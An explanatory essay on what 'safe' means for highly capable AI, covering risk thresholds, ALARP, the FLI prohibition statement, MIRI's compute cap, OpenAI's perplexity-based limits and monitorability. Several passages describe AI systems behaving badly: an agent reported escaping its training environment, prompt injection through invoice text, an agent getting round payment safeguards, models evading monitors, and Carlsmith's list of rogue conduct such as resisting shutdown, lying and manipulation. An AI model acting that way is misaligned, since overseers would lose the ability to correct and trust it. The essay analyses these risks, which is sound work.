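# What "safe" can mean for AI more capable than people, and how to judge claims of safety

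## What a claim of safety has to specify

AI safety is the field devoted to preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence. Part of it concerns systems more capable than the people who have to judge them. Highly capable AI outperforms skilled people across many kinds of intellectual work, while superintelligence would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Agreeing that such systems should be safe is much easier than specifying what would count as safe. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that legislatures, regulators and civil society have yet to agree on how much risk from AI a society should bear.

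Superintelligence does not exist yet, but at the end of 2026 the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the companies that build it.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Engineers in older industries have a settled vocabulary for discussing safety. Much of it comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), which publish a joint guide for people who write safety standards. That guide, *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after protective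 measures are in place.

*ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives water on a staircase as an example of a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how many people use the stairs, how likely they are to slip and whether there is a handrail.

ISO/IEC then define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The guide's first edition used "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the 2014 text treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Some specialists distinguish the two. In their lecture slides *Risk acceptance criteria*, Haugen and Rausand describe a tolerable risk as one that people live with in return for some benefit while they watch it and try to reduce it further, and an acceptable risk as one they will take more or less as it stands.

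Under either definition, safety is a matter of degree, since two products can both be safe and carry different residual risks. It is also a matter of judgement. The size of a risk can be measured, but according to ISO/IEC, whether the risk is tolerable depends on the context and on "the current values of society". They add that the tolerable level needs review as technology and knowledge change.

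The same guide defines "safe" as protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, not from all hazards, as many people assume. This limit is sensible for a helmet or a kettle, because people have had a long time to learn how these products can hurt them. It is harder to accept for highly capable AI, where much of the worry is about hazards that nobody has recognized. ISO/IEC also advise writers to drop "safe" or "safety" as an adjective where it adds nothing and to name the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". Under that advice, writers would also replace "safe AI" with a term that names the objective.

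### From "this model is safe" to a claim

A safety target states which harms a system must avoid, and how rare they must be, for the system to count as safe. A safety claim asserts that a particular system meets such a target under stated conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists what an organisation has to settle before it can judge any risk: the system's purpose and boundaries, its operating environment, its likely users, the safety goals and the criteria for acceptable risk. A complete claim specifies the system and its boundary, the use, the operating domain (the conditions of use that the claim covers), the harms and the threshold, and adds a period and a level of confidence.

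Suppose a software vendor offers a company an AI agent that pays its bills, and tells the finance director that "this model is safe". The company is imaginary, and pays 200,000 invoices a year. A full claim might run:

> From January to December 2027, version 3 of the agent will pay domestic supplier invoices for this company. The bank will block any payment above £50,000, and a clerk will approve every new payee. The agent will send at most 1 payment in 10,000 to the wrong payee or in the wrong amount, whether through error or through fraud by outsiders. The chance that the year's unrecovered losses exceed £500,000 is below 1 in 1,000. The evidence supports both figures with 95% confidence.

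This is a good deal longer than "this model is safe", and every phrase in it closes a gap.

If a safety claim doesn't specify the system and its boundary, the vendor can test the model in a laboratory while the company runs it with no payment limit and no clerk. The vendor can also replace version 3 with version 4 in March while everybody keeps relying on the tests of version 3.

If the claim does not specify the intended use, the agent ends up handling payroll and refunds. ISO/IEC also ask designers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. An example is a hurried manager telling the agent to skip the approval step. Yet Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems. Listing them is harder for the most advanced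 general-purpose models, because what they can do depends on the prompt and the tools connected to them.

A claim of safety has to specify the operating domain, because a vendor's good record on typed domestic invoices in a quiet month is weak evidence about how its system will handle foreign currencies, the year-end rush or invoices photographed on a phone.

A safety claim can be true and still mislead because of the harms it leaves out. The list above omits leaked bank details and late payment, which could put a small supplier out of business. It has to name fraud explicitly because some researchers would class fraud as a security problem. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) reserve "safety" for unintended harm and use "security" for resistance to deliberate attack. By their definitions, a thief who hides instructions to the agent in the text of an invoice (prompt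 injection) exploits a security weakness. Lin and colleagues have good reasons for the distinction, since the two problems need different tools, and they stress that a security breach can cause a safety failure. But a vendor who adopts their narrower definition of "safety" can call the agent safe even if a thief can use it to empty the account.

Without a threshold, "safe" is compatible with any error rate. A threshold that limits only how often errors happen is not much better. One error in 10,000 payments still allows 20 errors a year, and if all 20 were payments of £50,000, the company would lose £1 million. The claim therefore has a second figure, for severity.

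A claim of safety has to specify the period its risk estimate covers, which is easy to forget. A 1% chance of a serious loss each month comes to about 11% over a year.

Confidence describes how strong the evidence is. If the true error rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of *n* correct payments in a row would be 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. So roughly 30,000 test payments without an error support the first figure at 95% confidence, provided the test payments resemble the real ones. A vendor with 1,000 clean payments can support only a rate of about 3 in 1,000, thirty times the target. By the same calculation, supporting the limit on large yearly losses would take some 3,000 clean years, which no test can supply. The second figure therefore has to rest on the payment limit and the clerk, together with an argument for why those safeguards would work. Safety-critical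 industries put such an argument and its evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

### Three ways to say "safe enough"

The 1 in 10,000 figure in the payments claim was arbitrary. Regulators who need a defensible threshold have three main ways to set one.

The first is a fixed ceiling, a level of risk that nobody may exceed. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the upper limit on the yearly risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for any worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears a risk in the wider interest of society. A ceiling rests on the idea that each person has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever others gain. Haugen and Rausand describe a German rule that derives the ceiling for transport systems from the rate at which people die of "technological" causes such as work,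 machines, transport and sport. That rate is lowest among children aged 5 to 15, at 2 in 10,000 a year, and a new transport system may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to it, an increase of 5%. HSE objects that ceilings often push regulators into decisions about worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. Ceilings also give a company just under the limit no reason to reduce risk further.

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", provides that reason. Its classic statement is in a 1949 English judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. A mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may stop reducing the risk only on showing a "gross disproportion" between them. For example, HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an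 explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the rule applied to the payments agent, and a second automatic check would cost £40,000 a year and cut expected losses by £15,000. A company using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the check. Under ALARP it would have to buy the check unless a cost of 2.7 times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate. HSE offer no formula for deciding that, but they expect companies to bear a greater disproportion when the risk is larger, and Haugen and Rausand give a multiplier of 10 for risks near the upper limit. HSE also say that ALARP does not guarantee an absence of accidents.

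In practice, HSE combines the two rules. A risk above the ceiling is unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. Risks well below the ceiling are "broadly acceptable", and regulators would not usually require further reductions. Between these levels, ALARP is the main test.

The remaining method is comparison with a reference. France requires new guided transport systems to carry a level of risk "globally at least as good" as that of any equivalent existing system. "Globally" means that risk may rise for some passengers as long as the total does not. For AI, the obvious reference is a person doing the same job. If the company's clerks get 1 payment in 2,000 wrong, an agent that gets 1 in 10,000 wrong looks five times better. But the agent might repeat a single misreading across 300 invoices overnight, which a clerk would not do. Khlaaf and Myers West make roughly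 this argument when they reject average human performance as a threshold for safety-critical systems. They say AI systems fail in different ways from people, and less predictably. This is an objection to comparing average error rates. It has less force against comparing total harm, which would include the harm from all 300 errors. Neither comparison is usable once a system does work that no human has ever done.

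All three methods are hard to apply to very large harms. HSE accept that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity side of the calculation would appear infinite. They look to ALARP for a solution, but it is not obvious that ALARP provides one. If the harm is infinite, no cost of avoiding it is grossly disproportionate, and the duty to reduce the risk ends only when the developer gives up the project. Before ALARP can be applied, someone has to set a finite limit on the risk, which is more a political decision than an engineering one.

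### Vague targets and uncertain ones

A safety target is vague if it leaves the harms, the threshold, the conditions or the judge unspecified. Even when the target is clear, the evidence may not settle whether the system meets it. Having all the facts would resolve that uncertainty, but not the vagueness. If the company's auditors traced every payment the agent had made by the end of 2027, they could say whether it kept to 1 error in 10,000. They still could not say whether it was "safe", if that was all the vendor promised.

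One company's risk policy, assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), rules out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase, and commits to bringing risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level. The evaluators call these criteria "vague and discretionary" and score the company at 10% on whether it has defined its risk tolerance even in words. They grant that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, but this uncertainty does not excuse the vagueness. They argue that the company will operate with some tolerance for risk in any case, so it could state the one it uses now, ideally as a probability and a severity for each kind of risk.

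A vague term can be workable if outsiders interpret it. British safety law has relied on the vague phrase "reasonably practicable" for decades. Inspectors and courts apply it, and a body of agreed good practice settles most of its meaning before any dispute arises. When a company writes "severe harm" into its own policy and decides for itself what is severe, the term has neither outside judges nor agreed practice to define it. Khlaaf and Myers West make this point by citing Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. He held that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to bear. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of doing both.

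### Which harms, and which system

Even a claim with a definite threshold has to specify which harms the threshold applies to. Feakins and colleagues discuss a proposal that counts only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal in an AI system becomes a hazardous event only when the harm reaches that level, and who decides.

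In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a Safety Conception, on which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This covers bias, invasion of privacy and misinformation as well as AI-assisted terrorism and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. They contrast this with a Catastrophic Conception, on which the field chiefly concerns catastrophes from future systems, and an Engineering Conception, on which it is a branch of safety engineering.

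They ask which concept of safety would best serve two purposes, explaining what unites the field's central work and helping to reduce harm. On the first, they note that most technical research studies existing models and applies to harms of any size. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it was trained on, so a boundary between the two would be arbitrary. On the second, they compare imaginary research communities. A community that ranks projects purely by how much harm it expects them to prevent should prevent more harm than communities that exclude some projects in advance.

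Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it does not.

The argument from explanation is the better of the two. The other is nearly true by definition, because it makes harm reduction the goal and then compares a community that pursues exactly that goal with communities that accept a handicap. Funders can see results but not expected harm reduction, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. Work that is easy to assess has an advantage when projects compete on merit, whether or not it prevents the most harm, so the reply does not remove the worry. A single safety claim can cover both present and catastrophic harms. Its target can set different thresholds for wrong payments and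 for mass casualties. But meeting one threshold should not be presented as meeting the other, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right to fear companies that talk about distant catastrophe while resisting rules on present harms.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects to the word "model" in the phrase "this model is safe". The paper replies to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts that defined an AI system's safety largely as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe, who works in the tradition of the system-safety engineer Nancy Leveson, thinks this confuses safety with reliability. A component can be reliable or unreliable on its own, but safety is a property of the whole arrangement of model, software, operators, users, work rules and surroundings.

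Dobbe argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Facial recognition that works perfectly can be a grave danger to people its owner wants to persecute. Weather forecasts in aviation are often wrong, but flying stays safe because crews update them with live measurements and train for surprises. Similarly, the payments agent's worst error is kept to £50,000 by the bank's limit, not by anything in the model.

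Dobbe concludes from this that no model is safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. The first conclusion is hard to dispute. The second doesn't follow just from the premise that safety depends on context, which shows only that a general-purpose system needs many safety claims, or one claim with a very wide operating domain. Dobbe also argues that nobody understands the inner workings of large models well enough to state what they should never do. That is a serious problem, but it reflects present knowledge and could change.

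Some facts about a model also hold in every setting. A model that cannot plan a novel cyberattack cannot plan one for a bank, a hospital or a thief. Such arguments from inability weaken as models improve, and so does the boundary of the system. The bank's £50,000 limit protects the company only while the agent cannot get round it. An agent that can persuade the clerk to approve a false payee, or find a flaw in the bank's software, is a hazard to the safeguards, and a safety claim that treats the safeguards as fixed omits that hazard.

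## The call to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

If a capable enough system could defeat its own safeguards, one response is to forbid anyone to build it until someone has shown that it would be safe. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for this in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. A year later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a looser rule, under which AI companies would agree on limits to how capable their systems may become and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Both proposals make progress depend on safety without defining it.

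### The Statement on Superintelligence

Signatories of the one-sentence statement want a ban on developing superintelligence. It would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public gives its "strong" support, or "buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories who seldom appear on the same list: the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 names, including his own.

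FLI has described the superintelligence it wants prohibited in two ways. The text published with the statement describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's announcement uses "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed everyone at mathematics, programming and law but could not run a laboratory or win a negotiation might meet the second description but not the first.

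"Safely" is harder to define, and the signatories seem to want different standards. Bengio asks for AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment (the system pursues goals its makers did not intend) or through malicious use. Ordinary household appliances do not meet that standard. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks only for "adequate safety measures" and says that the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wants the risk of everyone dying, or of humanity losing control over the future, to be very low, but does not require it to be zero. A regulator could license a system under Russell's standard and refuse it under Bengio's on the same evidence.

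The statement makes scientists and the public the judges, but it doesn't specify which scientists count or how many of them must agree. Those scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, which is a forecast about the conduct of companies and governments as well as about a machine.

Hardin reports an FLI poll in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which does not follow, because a person can dislike the status quo, or have no opinion of it, without opposing a race. It is also unclear what percentage would count as "strong" buy-in. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology, from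 fire to the cellphone, had ever met both conditions. Probably few have, but people could usually repair or withdraw those technologies after something went wrong. The signatories' case depends on this not being true of superintelligence.

### A blueprint for the prohibition

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a separate organisation, expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, and they have proposed a more detailed plan. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They want it to be global because, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

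The coalition would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller ones. To stop secret projects, it would allow concentrations of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities. Since better algorithms can make a model more capable without extra computation, the coalition would also restrict some research.

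An inspector could enforce these rules without deciding what superintelligence is, but the cap would also stop people from training many other models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which nobody thinks is superintelligent, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the cap. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues defend the low cap by arguing that nobody knows how much computation is dangerous and that a cap set too high could be disastrous. They concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI and open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of such rule.

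They are much less exact about what would end the halt. It would last "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges", potentially decades. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, which few people would dispute, but they don't say what lower chance would be acceptable. Whoever had to lift the prohibition would need to know whether 1% was low enough, or one in a million.

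### Tegmark and Ball on what a law could require

Shapira hosted a debate on the statement in November 2025, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark, an MIT professor, defended the statement. Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed it.

Ball first objected that "superintelligence" is too vague to put in a statute. Aircraft and medicines need approval because legislatures passed laws that require it, and a law against superintelligence would have to define what it forbids. Ball expected any such definition to cover systems that people would want. He imagined one that has settled the unsolved problems of mathematics, speeds up many sciences, and is better than anybody at legal reasoning and writing code. He guessed that it would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark. Some of this has happened early, since AI has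 already solved several of the famous mathematical problems. The two FLI definitions support Ball's objection, because his imagined system might be legal under one and illegal under the other.

Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence. It could list the harms that society refuses to accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. If experts thought a system could plausibly cause one of these harms, the company would have to persuade independent specialists with no financial stake that it would not. Ball said this was a licensing regime rather than a ban on superintelligence. Tegmark didn't dispute the description, and said he had taken the idea from the rules for other technologies.

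The licence is a better proposal than the statement because it specifies some harms and who would judge them, but most of the vagueness is now in the threshold for approval. Anyone can recognise afterwards that a government has been overthrown, but the specialists would have to rule beforehand, and Tegmark's test is whether the harms are "small enough to be acceptable". This is close to the ISO/IEC definition of safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and likewise doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

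Tegmark had offered a different defence in an earlier exchange reported by Mowshowitz, saying that campaigners had been right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander argued similarly that a vague statement lets people find out how many others share their concern, and they can then work out a policy. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

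The comparison with child labour seems right as a defence of signing a statement, but it is weaker as a defence of the condition for lifting the ban. Although "child" was vague at the edges, everyone could recognise clear cases, and legislators could settle the edges by choosing an age, as the British Parliament did in 1833 when it barred children under nine from most textile mills. Nobody can point to a clear case of a safe superintelligence. Campaigners against child labour also did not have to say what evidence would make it acceptable again.

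Ball also argued that regulators do not generally ask a company to prove a negative. An aircraft maker does not have to prove that its plane won't crash. It makes affirmative statements about parts, such as that the composition of the metal in a turbine blade conforms to a certain standard. Other rules cover how information moves through the manufacturer and who is responsible for risk. Tegmark thought that this left out the overall safety requirements above such rules. A government wants to know how many hours a plane flies between failures, or that the chance of a reactor meltdown is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the company may meet the figure however it likes.

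Each of them described half of what regulators do. Aircraft rules limit the probability of catastrophic failures and also set standards for parts. Tegmark's reactor figure is a benchmark that American regulators use, rather than the text of a law. But Ball's distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because some claims that something won't happen can be tested. Nobody can prove that a plane will never crash, but engineers can gather evidence that planes of its type will crash less than once in so many million hours. Similarly, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove superintelligence safe, and says that people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things.

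That answers the objection about negatives, but a practical one remains. Engineers can add up the risks of an aircraft because they know its parts and how each part fails. Ball asked what the equivalent would be for a system that is "extremely general". He also feared that a regulator with authority over every use of AI would not stop at preventing catastrophes. He worried that workers and firms with something to lose would press for further conditions, such as that a model must not put anyone out of work, and would use the licence to block changes that benefit most people. He preferred to regulate the points where AI affects the physical world. Health inspectors check the restaurant that serves a sandwich, not the computers that ordered the ham. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, whether or not an AI model helped design them.

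The DNA example is a good one for harms that require a laboratory, but it does little about a system that breaks into computers or persuades people to act, and loss of control could begin in either of those ways. Ball's political worry is also reasonable, but it applies to any broad regulator and is not a reason to think that catastrophic risks cannot be listed.

Ball and Tegmark were closer on liability than they first appeared. Ball wanted courts to handle most harms after the event, and standards to develop from that experience over a decade or more. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball granted the point and added that a pandemic might do $100 trillion of damage, which would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave the victims mostly uncompensated. He accepted that such rare and enormous harms are a classic case for public policy beyond liability. Tegmark agreed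 that learning from accidents had worked well for cars and fire, but he thought it stops working once a technology is so powerful that one mistake is too many. He put hydrogen bombs and superintelligence in that class. They still disagreed about how likely extinction is and how soon it could come. Ball said he had seen no persuasive account of how extinction would happen.

### Studying a system that nobody may build

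Ball's best argument was that nobody can find out by speculation whether superintelligence is safe. Researchers have to build it, or large parts of it, he said, and study it under constraint. If the law forbids building it, either the research stops or a specially approved group carries on alone, with a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

In the exchange that Mowshowitz reports, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had read "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the words "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would proceed under them. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball. Another participant replied that developers can prove safety before they build, and that governments already ban unsafe technologies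 without concentrating power.

Studying weaker systems and reasoning upwards from them may not be enough to get round the problem. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, tests on weak systems would not reveal the most important problems, and it would be too dangerous to test strong ones. Scientists could then reach a consensus only through a theoretical argument or proof that holds for systems nobody has observed. This may be a good reason for a prohibition, but it also makes it hard to say what would end one. Supporters of the statement ought to say whether they think its first condition can be met.

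### What "safe" means for a medicine

Tegmark's model throughout the debate was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, as amended, requires a company to show that a drug is safe for the use described on its label, but American drug law has no general definition of a safe drug. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the Supreme Court recognised that few drugs are free of risk, and that the FDA generally considers a drug safe when the expected benefit justifies the risk. A drug that makes patients very ill can therefore be safe as a treatment for cancer but not for headaches.

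Tegmark used the story of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, to show why the burden should fall on companies, but his figure for the harm in the United States was far too high. He said that more than 100,000 American babies were born without arms or legs after their mothers took the drug. The documented American toll is 17 children. The German company Grünenthal put thalidomide on the market in 1957, and it harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy. The FDA had not approved it for sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application from 1960, kept refusing it because the evidence of safety was too thin.

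The true story suits his argument better in one respect. When Kelsey first turned the application down, she did not know that thalidomide deformed babies, and she had no rule about arms and legs to apply. She could refuse because the company had to supply the evidence and had not. Requiring the company to supply it is an advantage when the worst hazards may be ones that nobody has recognised. But the story also supports Ball's argument, because testing a dangerous product exposed people to the danger. The company had sent trial tablets to more than a thousand American doctors, and those tablets harmed some of the 17 children.

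In 1962, Congress tightened the rules on drug trials and began to require evidence that a drug works. Companies need approval to sell a drug, but they may still make an unapproved one and give it to volunteers. FLI's statement is stricter than drug law because it would prohibit *development*, which is where Ball says the evidence of safety has to come from.

In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide after all, for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. The molecule had not changed since 1960, but the FDA was judging it together with a different use, different patients and different precautions. An AI model that can do almost any intellectual work has no comparable label setting out its uses, users and precautions, and its risks would not fall mainly on the people who chose to use it.

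The kind of evidence used to approve drugs would not work as well for superintelligence. International guidelines suggest that around 1,500 people should have taken a medicine for long-term use before approval. If none of them suffers a particular harm, regulators can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 1 in 500. Rarer harms emerge once the drug is on sale, and regulators can then change the label or withdraw it. Calling a drug "safe" relies partly on being able to make those corrections. Tegmark can borrow the burden of proof and the independent judge from drug law, but he would need some other way to show that an irreversible harm is rare enough.

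### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose letting development continue in stages, with limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards.

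Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this view, a system could share its makers' goals exactly and still be unsafe, because nobody could check or correct it. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it, and they want every leading company to make the same commitment so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

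Limits need a scale. The one that OpenAI favours is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". They would use it alongside other evaluations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. If a passage has N tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its loss is the average

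> L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Better prediction means lower perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, progress in prediction is the main thing to track. Perplexity also reflects gains in efficiency, which a cap on computation misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who points out that much of the recent acceleration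 comes from using computation more efficiently. Two companies could therefore stay under the same limit on FLOP and end up with very different models.

### Why perplexity does not measure safety

Perplexity has faults even as a measure of capability. One is that it depends on how a company divides text into tokens, as O'Shei (2026) explains in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, e^−200. If one company's method splits the passage into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 2 and the perplexity is about 7.4. If the other's splits it into 80, the loss is 2.5 and the perplexity is about 12.2. The models predict the passage equally well, but only one of them might cross the limit. Companies could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a common text that no model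 had seen in training.

A more serious fault is that developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training, before the second stage teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan, chief science officer at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, raises this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post from 凤凰网, gives the figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart.

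Kaplan also thinks that a company could easily adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage might also push companies to work harder on the second, where he sees a greater risk of misalignment. He would keep the measure and add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

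Even a perfect measure of capability, with none of these faults, would not measure safety. Developers could make two copies of a model after its first stage of training, then train one to refuse requests for help with weapons and the other to fulfil them. Perplexity measured before that further training would be the same for both, so it could not distinguish them. Similarly, removing the bank's £50,000 limit from the payments agent does not change the agent's capability, but it increases the possible loss from one bad payment. O'Shei points out that nobody can tell from perplexity what an agent will do when it gets the credentials to use another company's software.

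Low capability can still support a safety claim through an argument from inability, since a model cannot carry out an attack it cannot plan. Making that argument from perplexity requires knowing which abilities appear at which score. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted this. Until someone can predict it, a limit set at a particular perplexity is a guess about where danger begins, much like MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

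OpenAI does not offer perplexity as proof of safety, so none of this refutes its proposal. The proposal uses perplexity to determine when companies should stop and produce evidence of safety, and that evidence has to come from something other than perplexity. The danger is that a company will call its model safe because it is below the limit.

### Monitoring as the first test

Altman and Brockman propose basing the first threshold on monitorability, which Faisal explains as developers' ability to follow a model's actions "reliably", even as its capabilities increase. This is a sensible place to start, because much of the evidence about a model's behaviour depends on being able to observe it. But the threshold may become harder to meet. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes models whose actions are getting harder to understand, and quotes Altman as saying "we are just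 sailing in unknown waters".

"Reliably" has to be defined with a number. If an agent attempts something forbidden in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and a monitor catches 99% of the attempts, then over 100 million tasks the agent will make 10,000 attempts, and 100 will go unnoticed. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those 100 attempts were. A monitor's record with one model is also weak evidence of how well it will work on the next, which may be better at hiding. This is presumably why Kaplan wants companies to track evasion separately. And monitoring is of limited use if a system acts faster than anyone can stop it.

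Constantin notes that the proposal also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Faisal adds that OpenAI calculated its published perplexity figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The scale also has no point that marks human-level ability, which is a problem for a limit "relative to people". Language models became better than people at guessing the next token years ago, when they were still poor at most intellectual work.

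*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained, and the company says the pause hurt its competitive position. But nobody has set a limit for the company to keep to. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and according to Faisal they don't mention governments.

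## Safety as avoiding loss of control

FLI and OpenAI both leave "safe" undefined. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most developed informal definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, where "safety" means avoiding a loss of control to AI.

### Rogue behaviour at scale

Carlsmith says an AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in certain ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. His examples include resisting correction or shutdown, lying about its abilities or motives, tampering with its own training, escaping from a closed environment, taking resources without permission, manipulating people, harming them to gain power, and helping other AI systems do any of these things. He thinks many kinds of advanced systems might have reasons to behave like this because power is useful for many goals, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. For example,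 an AI whose goal is to cut a hospital's waiting times has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not cut them afterwards.

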